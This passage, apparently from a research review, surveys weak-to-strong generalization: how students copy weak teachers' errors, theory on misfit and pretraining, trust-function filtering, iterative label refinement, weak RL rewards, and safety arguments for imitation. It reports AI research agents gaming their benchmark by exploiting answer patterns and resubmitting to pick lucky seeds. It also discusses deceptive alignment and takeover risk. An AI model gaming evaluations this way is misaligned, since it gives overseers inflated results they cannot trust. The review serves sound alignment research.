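Burns and colleagues also tested prompting on seven language datasets. Without training, most models did badly, but the largest did much better. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well as students fine-tuned on weak labels, though students trained with the confidence loss generally did better than both. The largest models may therefore not have needed weak labels for much of their success on these tasks.

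### How much students copy their teachers' errors

A student that copies its teacher perfectly has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) notes that methods that match a teacher's probabilities token by token train the student toward the weak model itself or a target derived from it. To beat the teacher, the student has to depart from that target where the target is wrong.

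Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some errors. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping when true accuracy was highest would have raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but identifying that point requires correct labels.

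Larger students copied fewer of the weak model's errors, even though they had more capacity to fit them. A small model's mistakes may have no pattern that a larger model can easily learn.

To test whether the pattern of errors matters, the researchers made sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels because independent errors cancel out, as they do in a vote. When the teacher was a simple classifier that used only some of the student's own features, the student could easily reproduce the teacher's mistakes and was barely more accurate than the teacher.

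In the most extreme test, they added the teacher's answer to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could imitate the teacher by reading the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

This matters for human supervision because language models learn from human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their results could therefore be too optimistic, because their large models were not pretrained to imitate small ones.

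### Mistakes the student can't represent

Charikar and colleagues (2024) explained the student's gain by how far it ends up disagreeing with its teacher. Suppose that the models predict numbers, that errors are average squared differences, and that the student is a linear model able to represent the truth exactly. Training picks the student closest to the teacher's labels. The teacher's error then has two parts, one that the student can represent and copies, and another at right angles to everything the student can represent. By Pythagoras' theorem,

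teacher's error = student's error + misfit,

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's predictions. If the two parts have lengths 3 and 4, the teacher's error is 25, the misfit is 16 and the student's error is 9. If the student can represent all of the teacher's mistakes, the misfit is zero and the student is a copy, much as when the prompt contained the teacher's answer.

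The theory therefore assumes that the student can't reproduce some of the teacher's errors. It also assumes that the student can represent the truth, and Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example of what happens when it can't. They construct two worlds that differ only in the truth. The teacher makes the same predictions in both, and the student learns the same predictions from it, so the misfit is 1 in both worlds.

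| World | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Second | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The student is worse than its teacher in the first world and better in the second. No amount of unlabelled data can show which world is real, so disagreement with the teacher is not by itself evidence of improvement. Telling the two worlds apart requires checking at least some predictions against correct answers.

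Li and Cai also show that a teacher's accuracy doesn't determine how useful it is. In another of their examples, two teachers have the same average error of 5, but one produces a student with an error of 3 and the other a student with an error of 6. The difference depends on whether the student can represent the teacher's largest errors.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, in work first circulated in 2025, extend the misfit result to other losses, including the KL divergence. They drop the requirement that the student can represent the truth, along with a condition on the shape of the student's possible predictions that modern classifiers usually violate. Their result has the form

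student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε,

with each term averaged over the different teachers and students that training could have produced. For squared error, the extra term ε is zero when the student predicts the average of all the teachers that could have led to it.

Suppose the right answer is 10 and a teacher predicts 8 or 12, depending on its training data. A student that predicts 10 in either case eliminates the teacher's squared error of 4. But if every possible teacher predicts 12, their average is also 12, and a student that matches that average is no more accurate than its teacher. As with a vote, averaging helps only if the errors differ from one teacher to another.

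### Early correction and later harm

The misfit results describe a student after training, while *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) follows one during training. Its examples contain easy clues, hard clues or both, like photographs of dogs that show a face, a small tail or both. The weak teacher can use only the easy clues, so it correctly labels almost every example that contains one and guesses at random on the rest.

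The student can learn the hard clues from examples that contain both easy and hard clues, because the teacher uses the easy ones to label those examples correctly. The student can then classify examples that have only hard clues, where the teacher was guessing. Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student at some point early in training classifies every training example correctly, including those the teacher mislabelled.

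In one simulation, 40% of examples had only easy clues, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. The teacher scored 85.1%. With 75 training examples, the student did about as well as the teacher, and with 2,000 it finished ahead of it. With 20,000, the student became almost perfect early in training, then got worse as it kept fitting the teacher's labels.

The researchers observed this late decline but didn't prove it. They explain it by the same weighting that makes the usual imitation loss concentrate on unlikely tokens. In the simulation, about 45% of all examples have a hard clue and a correct label, and about 15% have a hard clue and a wrong one. At the start, each example has a similar weight, so the correct labels have more influence because there are more of them. Once the student gives the true answer a probability of 99%, a correct label has a weight of 0.01 and a wrong one has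 a weight of 0.99. The correct labels now contribute 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0045 to the update and the wrong ones 0.15 × 0.99, or about 0.15, so the student begins to unlearn what it got right.

A test on altered images of handwritten digits showed a similar but weaker pattern. The teacher scored about 86%. The student scored 84.6% with 500 examples, 88.5% with 1,500 and 86.6% with 2,500. The results varied by one to four points between runs, so the rise and fall is only suggestive.

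This depends on the teacher guessing when it lacks an easy clue. A teacher that was consistently wrong about the hard examples would give the student a false pattern to learn.

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study a teacher whose only limitation is having too few neurons. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, they find that a much wider student's error can at best be the square of the teacher's, for example 0.01 when the teacher's is 0.1. Reaching this limit requires stopping training at the right time, because the student's error returns to the teacher's if training continues indefinitely.

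### Gains without a more capable student

A student can beat its teacher even when it has the same design and trains to completion. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves this for linear regression, where a model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. The teacher's errors come from learning on a limited number of noisy labels.

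A student that receives at least as many of the teacher's labels as there are coefficients can work out the teacher's coefficients exactly, including their noise. With fewer labels, it recovers only part of them, and it can beat the teacher if the part it misses is mostly noise. Suppose the true coefficients are 1 and 0, and the teacher's noisy estimates are 1.1 and 0.5. The teacher's total squared error is 0.26. A student that recovers only the first coefficient and leaves the second at zero has a total squared error of 0.01, while one that recovers only the second has 1.25.

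In their model, the student therefore beats the teacher only for certain numbers of labels. It needs enough to learn the useful information, but not so many that it also learns the noise. Depending on the noise and on how the inputs vary, the helpful range can be one interval or two separate ones. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, which also found that adding teacher-labelled examples eventually shrank the student's advantage towards zero.

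In these results, the student can beat the teacher without being more capable. It does so by discarding part of what the teacher has learned, which would not help if the teacher's errors were concentrated in the same directions as the useful information.

### What pretraining contributes

The students in the last three theories start with no useful skill, so the theories explain how a student can overtake its teacher but not whether training would preserve abilities it already had. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a pretrained student. The concept to be learned is so hard that a student starting from random weights learns almost nothing about it, even from correct labels, and so does worse than its weak teacher. Pretraining places the student close enough to the true concept for further training to work.

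They assume that the teacher's labels are at least somewhat correlated with the truth and that its systematic bias is limited. If d is the student's distance from the truth, they prove that training pulls the student towards the truth with a strength of at least

μd² − φd,

where μ is a constant that depends on the task and φ is the limit on the teacher's bias. This is positive only when d is greater than φ/μ. A student that starts further away improves until the teacher's bias stops it. For one that starts closer than φ/μ, the theorem promises nothing, and the bias may pull it away from the truth. The second student is in the same position as the quiz learner that began at 90%.

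Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of partly pretrained versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models. The ability to beat a weak teacher appeared fairly abruptly partway through pretraining. It tended to appear in versions that had begun to represent concepts as simple directions in their internal activity.

An experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that training on weak labels can make such knowledge easier to reach. They trained a simple classifier on correct labels to read answers from a student model's internal activity. Its accuracy averaged 72% before the student's fine-tuning and 78% after fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole student on correct labels gave 82%. The classifier was also clearly more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers, so these students had copied some of the weak model's mistakes while still holding information that could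 have corrected them.

### Learning when to trust the teacher

If wrong labels cause the harm, removing them should help. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network, called a trust function, to predict whether each of the teacher's answers is right. Its input is the teacher's internal activity at the end of an answer, which can contain signs of an error that the answer doesn't show. They train it on one dataset with correct labels, such as MMLU, then use it to score the teacher's answers on other datasets. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

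The table gives average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions. "All weak labels" means a random selection from the teacher's answers.

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student before training | All weak labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-7B | 43.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
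| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Filtering brought the students close to the scores they reached when trained on correct labels. On these questions, about 98% of the answers that a Qwen teacher's trust function selected were right. For OLMo2-13B, filtering with the trust function worked better than keeping the answers the teacher was most confident in (75.1), those on which two teachers agreed (76.7), or those that a separate reward model preferred (78.4).

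Even unfiltered labels improved every student, some only slightly, although the students started 20 to 30 points ahead of their teachers. This is evidence that a weak teacher doesn't always make a strong student worse. But OLMo2-1B also improved, from 43.1 to 49.0, when it trained on its own unfiltered answers. Those answers contained no new facts, so the model probably learned how to present an answer or became more consistent. The larger students may have gained in the same way, which could hide some loss of knowledge.

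The researchers used RL for maths, where filtering made less difference. Using a teacher that scored 4.3% on competition problems, they found that Qwen3-8B's score rose from 18.9% to 26.0% with unfiltered answers, 26.6% with trusted ones and 27.4% with correct ones.

Trust functions still need some correct labels to learn from. They worked on new datasets of the same kind but were less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

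### Automating the search for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published a more ambitious attempt, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was predicting which chat reply people preferred.

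Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Wen and colleagues also tested the student with a carefully optimised prompt and no training, but they give its score only in a chart. The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 measures how much better the agents' method was than the tuned ones, not how much either improved the student.

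One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher as an unreliable witness. It starts with the untrained student's own preference between two replies, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example, and combines the two using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, and the teacher, which is right 60% of the time on such examples, picks B. The probability that A is better is then

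(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%.

The student trains on this figure instead of the teacher's label, and the process repeats with the improved student. If the student's own predictions favored no answer, the figure would be 40%, which just follows the teacher. The method therefore works only when the student's own predictions are already useful.

The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, allowing changes only to the settings. The best one worked for checking both maths and code. The other worked for maths but failed on code because it relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much worse for code.

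The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In maths, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. In coding, they grouped the solutions by which model had written them and worked out which groups were more often right. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to pick lucky random seeds. The best method's success on other tasks suggests that its high score wasn't just luck, but repeated submissions may have inflated it.

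Wen and colleagues then tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they elicited these preferences poorly, because they made the model choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first.

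## How should people supervise models that match or exceed their data sources?

Weak-to-strong experiments simulate a situation that mathematicians had already reached by late 2026. That November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. No human text contained a proof, so nobody could have taught a model to write one by demonstration. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes frontier models as superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems.

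People could still check the proof, which is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language whose software verifies every logical step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it took about a day to confirm that Lean's shared library already contained a correct statement of the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker processed the whole proof in under 28 minutes. But KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out that nobody had yet understood it.

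This is close to an ideal case for the common advice that once a model is better than its demonstrators, people should judge its work instead of showing it what to do.

### Why a weaker judge can still help

Suppose the quiz tutor stops writing answers for the learner to copy. The learner, still at 90%, writes two answers to each question, and the tutor works out the question and picks whichever answer matches. The learner gets both answers right 81% of the time and exactly one right 18% of the time. In those mixed cases the tutor picks the right one 70% of the time, so the share of right answers among the picks is

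0.81 + 0.18 × 0.7 = 93.6%.

Learning from this tutor's demonstrations would lower the learner to 70%, but training on the tutor's picks as a judge raises it to 93.6%, even though judging is no easier for the tutor than answering.

The calculation assumes that the tutor makes only occasional mistakes on any given type of question. If the tutor is instead right 70% of the time because they always get three out of ten types of question wrong, repeating the process has a very different effect.

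| Rounds of judging | Learner's accuracy, tutor slips at random | Learner's accuracy, tutor always wrong on three types in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 89.7% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 82.9% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 75.6% |
| Many | 100% | 70% |

After one round, the two tutors look equally good. In later rounds, the second tutor teaches the learner its misconceptions as thoroughly as if it had demonstrated them. Early improvement is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good enough for further training.

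### Where judging is easier than doing

Someone who finds it easier to judge answers than to produce them can do better than this tutor. Checking is easiest when the answer itself contains the evidence needed to verify it. Finding a route that visits every town on a map exactly once may take a huge search, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap from two others, in which people can recognise a name they couldn't recall or great prose they couldn't write.

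*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally, without measurements, that the gap is especially wide in creative work, because a writer has to search for something both good and new. It also notes that an approximate judge of quality raises the expected quality of the chosen output but can't guarantee that the output is correct.

For ordinary exam questions, verifying an answer can be almost as hard as producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found this on MATH and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when models had no reference answer. Smaller models were worse at verifying, and both tasks were much harder than picking from a list of options. Verifying is probably this hard because a bare final answer gives a judge little to check, so the judge has to solve the problem again.

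Long proofs in ordinary prose can be even harder to check. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes receiving an AI-generated proof of a problem they had once failed to solve. They couldn't see the intuition behind the proof or keep track of its notation, even though it was in their own research area. AI systems asked to look for faults found none. The researcher decided it would be easiest to prove the result themselves.

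Even when a proof is formally verified, people still need to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Checking the formal statement was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had written and vetted it beforehand.

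Writing the standard for a judge to apply also requires producing answers, which can be harder than judging them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that models asked to list all the acceptable answers to a question leave some out, although they are better at judging an answer they are given. The omissions carry over into the RL reward. If the list for a question contains "0.5" and "one half" but not "50%", training will penalize a model for correctly answering "50%".

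An engineer can measure how often a judge fails to select a correct answer when the model has produced one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) takes the share of questions on which at least one of K attempts is correct and subtracts the share on which the judge selects a correct answer. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly at least once in 100 attempts, and the judge selects a correct answer for 70%, the gap is 20 percentage points. Computing the gap requires known correct answers for at least a sample of questions.

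### Weak demonstrations followed by weak comparisons

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, tested what happens when people can neither demonstrate nor judge reliably. They mostly used small language models in place of people. For each training set, they fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to one half and used its answers to the other half as weak demonstrations.

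For the weak comparisons, the researchers trained another copy of the small model to choose between two answers. Each training example paired a correct answer with a poor one from a partly trained version of the demonstrator. The students, which had 7 billion or 70 billion parameters, learned to solve GSM8K maths problems, write database queries, and follow instructions while refusing unsafe ones.

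Students that imitated the weak demonstrations did better than the small models on every task, as in other weak-to-strong experiments, but clearly worse than students trained on correct answers. The researchers then tried to close this gap with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on comparisons. DPO gives an answer y the score

β ln( π(y) / π_SFT(y) ),

where π is the current model, π_SFT is the model after imitation and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. It then applies the same pairwise loss as T-REX, so training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

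Suppose imitation has left a student copying a slip 99% of the time and giving the right answer 1% of the time. A judge prefers the right answer, and training continues until the scores imply a 90% preference for it. With a strong penalty (β = 3), the odds of the right answer only have to double, so the student now gives it about 2% of the time. With a weak penalty (β = 0.3), the odds have to rise about 1,500-fold, which takes the right answer to about 94%. Training can therefore correct the slip under the weak penalty but leaves it in place under the strong one. If the judge had preferred the slip, training with the weak penalty would have reinforced it just as strongly.

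*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model that scores answers in this way can rank every correct answer above every wrong one after raising the probability of correct answers by only a constant factor. If the model almost never produced correct answers before, it may still almost never do so.

Ye and colleagues found that when comparisons were always right, DPO improved the students and weaker penalties worked better. When the comparisons came from the small model, weak penalties led to overoptimisation, where the student gets better at matching the judge's preferences but worse at the task. Strong penalties prevented this but also prevented large corrections. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter student supervised by a 2-billion-parameter model.

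| Round | DPO | Iterative label refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 37.4% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 38.5% |
| 4 | 34.1% | 37.9% |

These DPO results use only the 15% of comparisons in which the judge was most confident. Using all the comparisons gave an accuracy of about 32% after one round. Three versions of the loss designed for noisy preferences helped little, finishing between 33.9% and 35.3%. Some of these methods assume that the judge errs at random, but a small model's errors follow a pattern.

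### Using comparisons to repair the dataset

Iterative label refinement (ILR), the method in the right-hand column, uses comparisons to change the demonstrations instead of the model:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train one model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions it did not train on, so that it can't simply repeat a memorised mistake.
3. Ask the weak judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
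4. Replace demonstrations where the judge prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident choices.
5. Train a new student on the revised dataset, starting again from the original pretrained model.

Restarting lets the student change a lot between rounds without carrying over errors from the previous student. ILR did better than DPO in all four simulated pairings of task and models, though the gains in the table are only about two points.

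Ye and colleagues say that the data improves as long as the judge chooses the better answer more than half the time. The exact threshold depends on who is better, the model or its data. Let a be the share of questions where only the new answer is right, b the share where only the existing one is right, and c the judge's accuracy on these questions. If the judge decides every replacement, the dataset improves when

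c > b / (a + b).

The further a dataset falls below the model, the less accurate a judge has to be to improve it. If the demonstrations are 90% right and the model is 70% right, with independent errors, a is 0.07 and b is 0.27, so the judge has to be right more than 79% of the time. If the model is 90% right and the demonstrations are 70% right, as in the quiz, the judge only has to be right about 21% of the time.

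Performance fell on every task when Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without any comparisons, even though this formula seems to imply that a good enough model needs no judge. They suspect the cause is the decline that can occur when models train on their own uncurated output. The quality of a dataset therefore depends on more than the accuracy of individual answers.

In a version of the experiment with people, online workers spent one to two minutes writing each of 1,000 chat answers and 30 to 60 seconds on each comparison. A 70-billion-parameter model was trained on the results. ILR improved it over two rounds, while DPO improved it slowly with a strong penalty and levelled off with a weak one. For more than 20% of the questions, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better than the human one. For example, one worker had described a "random forest"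 as an unmapped wood, and a judge replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method.

Workers preferred fewer of the model's answers in the second round, either because the remaining human answers were harder to beat or because the model's answers had become harder to assess. The workers were limited by time rather than ability, and GPT-4o did the final scoring. The researchers tested only DPO, so training a separate reward model and then using ordinary RL might work better when comparisons are weak.

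### Reinforcement learning with weak rewards

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of RL with three poor sources of reward. They trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on maths, science and graph puzzles, using only problems that a model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts.

In the first set of runs, rewards were correct but scarce. Trained on eight maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept earning more reward for about 300 updates and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum reward after 55 updates and gained only 10.8 points.

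The researchers made the rewards noisy by replacing some correct answers in the key with the model's most common wrong answer. Most models tolerated a key with 30% wrong answers. Qwen models still improved in maths and science when 70% were wrong, but Llama's results in those subjects and Qwen's on graph puzzles got worse when 50% or more were wrong. In maths, Llama earned almost the same reward however many answers were wrong, which suggests it was memorising the key.

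Qwen may have tolerated a bad answer key because RL was bringing out skills it already had rather than teaching it new ones. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes helped as much as correct ones.

The last runs used no answer key. Rewarding a model for its own confidence made performance collapse in every setting. Rewarding agreement with the most common answer helped only the Qwen models specialised in maths. In science, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then collapsed after 500 updates as it converged on a single output, which always matched the most common answer. The judgements of the tutor with three misconceptions also help at first and do harm later.

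Llama failed even though its answers were more varied than Qwen's. Its reasoning often didn't support its correct answers, according to a language model that graded it. To test whether better reasoning before RL would help, the researchers prepared several versions of Llama-3.2-3B. They first trained some versions on about 52 billion tokens of maths text, then fine-tuned every version on the same 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning or just the final solutions.

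| Preparation before RL | Eight problems | Most common answer as reward | 70% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned Llama | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Final solutions | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Full reasoning | Modest gain | Modest gain | No clear gain |
| Maths text, then final solutions | No clear gain | No clear gain | Modest gain |
| Maths text, then full reasoning | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

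Rahman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on explicit reasoning is necessary for substantial learning from weak rewards, although there was a modest gain without it when rewards were noisy. The full reasoning also contained about four times as many tokens as the final solutions, so some of its benefit may come from the additional text rather than its content. The study shows that good demonstrations can prepare a small model to learn from a weak reward. Because all of the reasoning had led to correct answers, it doesn't show whether weak demonstrations can do the same.

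### The case for keeping imitation

Some imitation is worth keeping because it prepares models for RL and teaches them to follow a format. Rahman and colleagues had to use instruction-tuned Llama models in their main experiments because the untuned ones didn't reliably follow the answer format.

Norms are a stronger reason to imitate demonstrations. In Ye and colleagues' safety task, 500 of the 10,000 training examples concerned unsafe requests. How politely to refuse such a request is less settled by a standard outside human behaviour than whether a proof is correct. If people's considered examples define the right behaviour, a model that copies them exactly has succeeded, and the level of the examples doesn't hold it back.

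There is also a safety argument for imitation. Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, describes the appeal of a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Such a system "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it would not plot to take over the world unless its user would. In response to the objection that the user may be bad at the task, Christiano suggests having the system imitate a person who has help from another AI, so that the demonstrator could improve along with the learner.

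Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend the design more strongly in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They answer six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. One argument, known as deceptive alignment, is that a system with other goals might imitate people during training and behave differently later. Their main reply is that the training aims for a system nobody can distinguish from a person, and such a system should be about as dangerous as a person.

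Christiano objects that real systems will only approximate this target, and the closest copy may be useless, like the block-stacking robot that always fails. He concludes that approximate imitation doesn't guarantee that a system will avoid unwanted actions, and that we wouldn't want a guarantee that also ruled out useful new behaviour.

This worry has some support, because a low value of the usual imitation loss doesn't rule out rare, dangerous actions. Suppose an imitator copies its demonstrator exactly, except that at each step it has a 0.1% chance of doing something the demonstrator would never do. This adds only −ln 0.999, or about 0.001, to the average loss per step, but over 1,000 steps the chance of at least one such action is 63%. One reply is to imitate only a narrow range of behaviour that the system can learn almost exactly, but this gives up much of the system's usefulness.

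Christiano's fallback is to maximise either a reward inferred from people's behaviour or a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. This returns to judging, which has its own risk that optimisation will produce behaviour the learned reward wrongly favours. Christiano acknowledges problems with maximisation and still thinks it is worth trying to fix direct imitation.

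Training on human judgements instead of demonstrations still involves imitation. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, notes that object-recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. In the same sense, a reward model trained on people's choices copies human judges, including any errors they consistently make.

When a model already exceeds people, the safety argument for imitating them is hard to separate from the limit that imitation puts on the model's capability. Once RL has taken a model beyond human ability, its earlier imitation training no longer limits what it does.

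### Testing whether a dataset is below the model

Before fine-tuning a capable model on a dataset, an engineer can check whether the data is likely to improve the model or make it worse. Each part of the following test has a precedent, but combining them is an inference from the evidence, and none of these studies tested the whole procedure.

1. Compare the references with the model's own samples. Take the samples before any training on the dataset, and show judges each pair in random order without revealing the source. If there is an answer key, grade both. With 200 pairs the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so a 55% preference for either side means little. It also helps to look separately at pairs of similar length, since judges may reward length or fluency.
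2. Test the model on hard tasks before and after fine-tuning on a small part of the dataset. The tasks need correct answers from outside the dataset, so a held-out part of it won't do. They should include long problems, where the Qwen models lost far more ability than they did on MMLU.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the model on its own answers to the same prompts, with the same amount of text and the same training settings.

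The results would then suggest different explanations:

| Blind comparison favours | After training on the references | After training on the model's own text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | Better | Little change | The model can still learn from the dataset |
| Model's samples | Worse | Little change | The dataset is probably below the model |
| References | Worse | Little change | The answers are good but work in an unfamiliar way or omit steps |
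| Either | Worse | Equally worse | The training settings or software are at fault |
| Either | Better | Equally better | The model is learning format or consistency |

Even when the model's samples are better than the references and training on the references makes the model worse, the references' unfamiliar style could be part of the cause. De la Fuente and Conmy's approach can help separate the effect of style from that of content. The model rewrites the references in its own words without changing their content, and is then trained on the rewrites. If the harm remains, the content is the more likely cause.

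If a dataset's answers are worse than the model's, experiments support several alternatives to copying them. A checker can select the model's own successful answers for training, as in ReST-EM. If only weak judges are available, they can compare the reference answers with new ones and keep the better ones, as Ye and colleagues did. Their student models were pretrained but had not been trained on the task, so we can only infer that this would also protect a model that already reasons well. A few examples may be enough to teach a format, though the evidence for using as few as eight comes from one small model.

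It is also an inference that people should spend their writing time on norms, leave problem-solving to the model, and keep a fixed set of questions with trusted answers out of training. Without that set, nobody would notice the harm done by a judge like the tutor with three misconceptions, because the learner agrees with that tutor more as the learner's true accuracy falls.
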